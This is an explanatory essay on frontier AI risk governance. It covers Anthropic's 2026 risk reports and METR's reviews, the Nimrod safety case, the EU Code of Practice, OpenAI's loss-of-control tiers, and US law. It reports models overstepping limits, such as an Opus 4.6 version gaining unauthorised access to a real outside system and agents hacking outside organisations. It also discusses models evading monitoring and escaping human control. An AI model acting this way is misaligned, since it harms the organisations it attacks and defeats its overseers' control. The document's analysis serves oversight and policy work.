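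### Why the misalignment rating rose in August

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its rating from very low to low. The report covered models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic also reorganised the argument around eight claims. It divided the main risk into three kinds of misalignment, and for each of them

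risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards miss

The three results then add up to the total.

| Kind of misalignment | How serious Anthropic thinks it is | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

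These account for five of the eight claims. Two others are that the eight ways a model could cause harm cover enough of the danger, and that the risk from misalignment someone creates on purpose is low.

The remaining claim, which Anthropic lists first, is that its models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining human oversight. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that people looked for bad behaviour and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. According to Zvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

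This resembles the problem of a flood that disables both backup generators at a nuclear plant. Suppose the first claim is true, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 1 in 1,000, and safeguards would miss it one time in ten. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If the first claim is false, those figures might rise to 1 in 50 and nine in ten, which would put the chance at 1.8 in 100. (All these figures are invented.) If there is a 5 percent chance that the first claim is false, the overall risk is

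0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1.8/100 ≈ 1 in 1,000

The small chance of being wrong about one claim has made the total about ten times as high.

Anthropic thought its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the three kinds of misalignment, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Zvi agrees with the new rating. He points out that Anthropic rated deliberately created misalignment as "low", so it could not have rated the total any lower.

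He is less convinced by some of the arguments. He doubts that Anthropic's safeguards would catch severe misalignment that was widespread and still unknown, because Anthropic's tests would already have missed it. He also doubts that ruling out eight specific dangers is much evidence about the rest. He thinks ruling them out would be better evidence if Anthropic had not prepared for them, because they would then be more like the surprises it might face.

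Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in August 2026. It reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less sure of this rating than before because its best task-based tests were saturated, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes.

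### METR's reviews of the two reports

METR reviewed parts of both reports. It found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. If METR had relied only on the evidence in that section, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

The staff survey was one of the main problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the argument depended on the survey because the tests had mostly saturated. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and limited choice of answers. Its earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A participant who thought Opus 4.6 had a 45 percent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher would have given the same answer as one who thought it had no chance.

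Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which left at most 15 real answers. Even if Anthropic had chosen those 15 people at random and all had said no, up to about 18 percent of its technical staff could have disagreed (with 95 percent confidence). Agreement among staff also would not have proved that they were right.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could become dangerous earlier by greatly speeding up research that people still direct. This objection looked stronger after November, when Anthropic declared its threshold met although it had not found that current models could replace its researchers.

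METR did not accept Anthropic's argument, but it agreed with the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By the time of its review, METR had further test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The weakness of the argument still matters because Anthropic could use it again for a later model and reach the wrong conclusion.

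METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but had little means of checking its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

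METR had much more information for the section on automated research because it was also studying Anthropic's pace of progress. It saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

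Both can be true, since the threshold concerns what AI can do and the rating concerns the danger that remains. But Anthropic's February argument depended on its models being far below the threshold. If the July models had crossed it, the company would have needed a different argument for the same rating, probably one based on safeguards or the models' good behaviour.

Even with that access, METR could not settle the question. It notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the published study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

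### Which of Nimrod's faults recur

Anthropic's argument about sabotage, like the Nimrod safety case, depends partly on a good record. In February the company argued that people had used its earlier models so widely that they would probably have noticed any dangerous goals. Anthropic also explained the limits of this reasoning, which the Nimrod safety case did not. The company wrote that the argument works only when a new model is similar to one that people have already used extensively, and that the argument can't show that all future models will be safe.

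The record was also less complete than Anthropic knew. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while collecting records for METR, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains.

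This incident alone would not have shown that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, but Anthropic had used a lack of warning signs as evidence and would have had to explain the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. The people responsible for the Nimrod also had earlier incidents to learn from, but they had less excuse for missing them because they did not have hundreds of millions of records to search.

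Like the Nimrod's safety case, the February report missed an important danger, the gap in the contractors' filters. The Next Web considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage.

Length is another shared problem. The August report is 186 pages long, and Zvi, who writes about AI full time, found it hard to get through and apologised in advance for any misreadings, though he welcomed its careful definitions. Some of the length is difficult to avoid, because outside reviewers would have less to check in a shorter report.

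Anthropic's reports avoid other faults of the Nimrod safety case. Anthropic wrote them itself and consulted staff who use the models every day, so it did not outsource the thinking or ignore the operators. METR examined whether the arguments were sound, not just whether Anthropic had followed a process. Anthropic has also raised ratings when it learned of problems, so the reports were not simply filed away.

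The Nimrod safety case did not account for the aircraft's age. Anthropic has the opposite problem because its models change so quickly that a safety argument can be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. METR published its more thorough review of the August report 16 weeks after the cut-off date of July 15, and Anthropic released a stronger model four days later.

Anthropic's title, "Risk Report", is close to the name Haddon-Cave wanted for safety cases. He hoped a new name would make authors look for danger rather than confirm that all was well. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may be better at undermining oversight than it believes. It could go further by having a separate team write the strongest argument that the risk is high and publishing that argument with the report.

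### Who can reject the case

QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not done that job properly. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team helped produce the case and then accepted it. On an oil platform, by contrast, the operator writes the case and a separate regulator decides whether to accept it.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the Nimrod's. In February, Anthropic concluded that its own arguments about sabotage and known weapons were "sufficiently strong" to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. The company's leaders normally approve the reports, and in August its trust did not use its power to request an outside review.

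METR can tell the public that an argument is weak, but it can't make Anthropic withdraw a model. People were already using Opus 4.6 when METR rejected the February argument about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report, so its criticism could improve the argument without affecting the decision to release the model. METR had even less power in the October review, because Anthropic could have prevented it from publishing the review.

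METR's access has improved, and it expects different terms for future reviews. Better access makes its judgements more reliable but doesn't give it the power to stop a release. A regulator that had to accept each safety case before release would have that power, but it would need enough experts to understand the arguments. It could also delay useful models for months if every review took as long as METR's eleven-week study.

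A regulator could reduce the delay by accepting one safety case for a group of similar models. Anthropic tried something like this in its 2025 pilot, when it argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a defined scope. The regulator could set that scope and require a new case when a model exceeded it, for example by saturating the tests that supported the original argument. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have needed a new case for automated research before its release, because its score of 0.613 was above the level that Anthropic had used to rule out the danger.

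## Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice and US state law

Anthropic doesn't need a regulator to accept its risk reports before it releases a model, even in the European Union. But the EU's AI Act lets officials demand a developer's safety arguments and act if those arguments are inadequate. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. It presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

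Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

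### Tiers, margins and the duty to stop

Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others. For each of the four, it works through these steps:

1. **Estimate the risk.** The company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
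2. **Set tiers.** It defines measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a level that the model has not reached.
3. **Justify them.** It explains why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk from the model, acceptable.
4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, for later improvements, and for safeguards that someone gets around or switches off.
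5. **Decide.** The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict or recall the model.

Suppose a tier starts at a score of 60 on a test of hacking ability. If the test could understate a model's ability by 10 points, and better tools could add 5 points after release, the company should allow a 15-point margin and treat a model that scores 45 as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

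The duty to consider overall risk matters because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. But the duty covers only one model's risks, so it doesn't limit the total risk from all developers.

In the earlier notation, a signatory promises that R(c, m) ≤ T, but it chooses T itself and can express both the risk and the threshold in words. The Code allows "moderate" as an estimate of risk, for example. It also doesn't define "acceptable", so a signatory has to argue that its tiers achieve a goal it partly set itself.

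### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Signatories must send the office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time they release the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that argument. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. Unlike the operator of a British oil platform, the company doesn't have to wait for its regulator's approval before going ahead.

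The AI Office can challenge the criteria because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing to supply information, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

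These are strong powers, but the AI Office has no numerical limit to enforce. It would have to show that a company's tiers were unsuitable for keeping risk acceptable, and the company's own experts would probably argue otherwise. It also needs enough skilled staff. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

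The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

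The first serious dispute concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Code explicitly covers development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

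By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to use its full powers. The signatories, who include Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want officials to be able to verify test results. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined a developer or ordered a model's recall under these rules.

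### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the Code, shows how much freedom a company has. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The tiers for loss of control are as follows:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks reliably, but less well than experts, and deceive people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted |
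| 2 | Match a human expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, and act so stealthily that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

These descriptions are specific enough for an outsider to question OpenAI's judgement. If a model evaded a range of monitors in published tests, OpenAI would have to explain why it had not placed the model in Tier 2. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached one.

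OpenAI builds in some caution. It regards a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, which answers one of Collman and colleagues' criticisms of developers. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. But it doesn't say how large its safety margins are or how much residual risk it accepts.

The published framework also falls short of the Code in two ways. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI gives none, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The Code also requires a description of the safeguards needed at each tier, but OpenAI lists safeguards without matching them to tiers. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may fill these gaps.

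A third difference is scope. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The Code's duty to stop covers development and use generally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under OpenAI's narrower scope a company might not have to apply its criteria before the most worrying kind of accident.

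### Where another model is the yardstick

The Code mainly sets an absolute standard, but it uses comparisons in several places. The first makes the requirements stricter, because companies will often have to use at least the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. They can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk. Matching the industry average is often not enough, and even a company with the best methods has to show that the risk is acceptable. American factories face two similar tests for toxic air pollution.

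Comparison can also reduce a company's duties. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If this is true of every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. This saves effort when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed.

Several conditions limit this exemption:

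- The reference model must have passed a full assessment that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code's publication.
- The company must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the company's own models and for any whose weights and other necessary details it can examine.
- The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
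- The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no weaker safeguard or other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A company would therefore find it hard to use a rival's secret model as an excuse. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. Six months is a long time for a dangerous model to stay in use without outside testing, although the company still has a general duty to keep risks acceptable.

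The conditions have two weaknesses. First, models released before the Code can serve as references without passing its assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This matters less each year as those models fall further behind the newest ones. Second, risk could creep upward, because each new model could score slightly higher than its reference and then become the reference for the next. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring comparison with the last model that outside evaluators had tested.

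The Code's security rules contain a more direct comparison with peers. They exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's clause about theft. The exemption covers only security, so the company must still have safeguards against misuse and loss of control.

Even this narrow exemption could cause problems. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities count, so it might exempt a model that is worse than a freely downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, which a terrorist could have good reason to steal. A sensible reading would require the downloadable model to be better in every dangerous area. The rule would still allow some risk creep, because the careless release of one model can remove the security duty for every weaker model.

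Under the Code, an accident or near miss involving a similar model can also oblige a company to reassess its own. A rival's failure then gives the company a reason to be more careful, unlike a clause that lets it be less careful because its rivals are.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds, and how they apply safeguards based on the results. The law doesn't set the thresholds or limit how much risk may remain. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

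California's law is in one respect stricter than the companies' clauses about rivals. In deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, a company can disregard information its model provides if that information is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so it can't discount dangerous advice just because a rival's chatbot also gives it.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act no longer contains the ban. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

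| | EU Act and Code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company describe its thresholds? | Yes, with measurable tiers for four risks | Yes | Yes |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signs the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a general rule against release at unacceptable risk? | Yes, if it signs the Code | No | No |
| Does the law set a numerical limit on risk? | No | No | No |
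| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. It would have to commit 600 separate violations in California to face the same total.

Both state laws make it harder for a company to ignore its promises, but neither prevents it from making weak ones. A company that set a very high risk threshold and followed it could comply while releasing a dangerous model. The original New York bill would have closed this gap by barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, though courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

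### Federal commitments and proposals

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Such standards could improve how companies check their own work without limiting how much risk they accept.

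In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that goes further. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and hire independent evaluators with access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models. The evaluators would publish their own conclusions about the risk.

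One of several options Anthropic offers for blocking unsafe models would let a federal agency act if the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict those already in use. Anthropic also suggests that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The risk test would be absolute, because a rival's carelessness would not change the result, but "significant" would still need a definition.

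One of Anthropic's suggested protections against government overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The outcome would then depend heavily on who evaluated the model. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. This would be especially important if the evaluators' findings could block a release.

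Anthropic's proposal would restrict it more than its current policy does, since that policy rarely requires it to delay when rivals are level with it. The two positions are consistent because a federal law would also apply to its American competitors. Anthropic also proposes that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. Courts could then find a company careless even if it had done everything the agency required.

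### The tugboats without radios

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether a company is careful enough if it matches its peers. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have given them reason to seek shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that most companies did not supply their tugs with radios.

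In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is often reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts, not the industry, had the final say. The case arose in maritime law, but American courts apply the principle to negligence more widely. Following custom is evidence that a company took reasonable care, and falling below it is evidence that the company didn't, but neither settles the matter. (Medicine is a partial exception, since courts have traditionally given more weight to what other doctors do.)

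An AI developer that only matches its peers therefore has a useful defence, but not a complete one. Hand later suggested a way to judge what reasonable care requires, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the probability, P is the amount of the reduction.

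Suppose a better filter would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. (The figures are invented.) It would prevent an expected loss of $4 million a year, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. If a new model were ten times as dangerous, the same filter would prevent an expected loss of $40 million a year, and omitting it would be negligent even if no other developer used one. Under this formula, as under an absolute standard, developers must do more as models become more dangerous. But the formula sets no fixed limit on risk, so a large risk can remain if reducing it would cost too much. It also gives safety less weight than Britain's ALARP rule does.

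The tug owner's case was weak partly because radios were cheap, reliable and already in use at one other company. The principle would be easiest to apply to AI safeguards that also already exist, such as checking that filters cover every route to a model. Published safety frameworks could help an injured person show that a precaution was feasible. A developer would be harder to fault for failing to detect hidden goals in a model if nobody knew how. The injured person could argue that the developer should have delayed the release, but a court would then have to weigh the benefits other users would have lost.

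Negligence law also mainly makes companies pay after harm has occurred. If a disaster caused $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion, the threat of a lawsuit would give it a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what Hand's formula required on precautions. A court would also have to find the developer responsible, which could be difficult if a criminal had used several companies' models.
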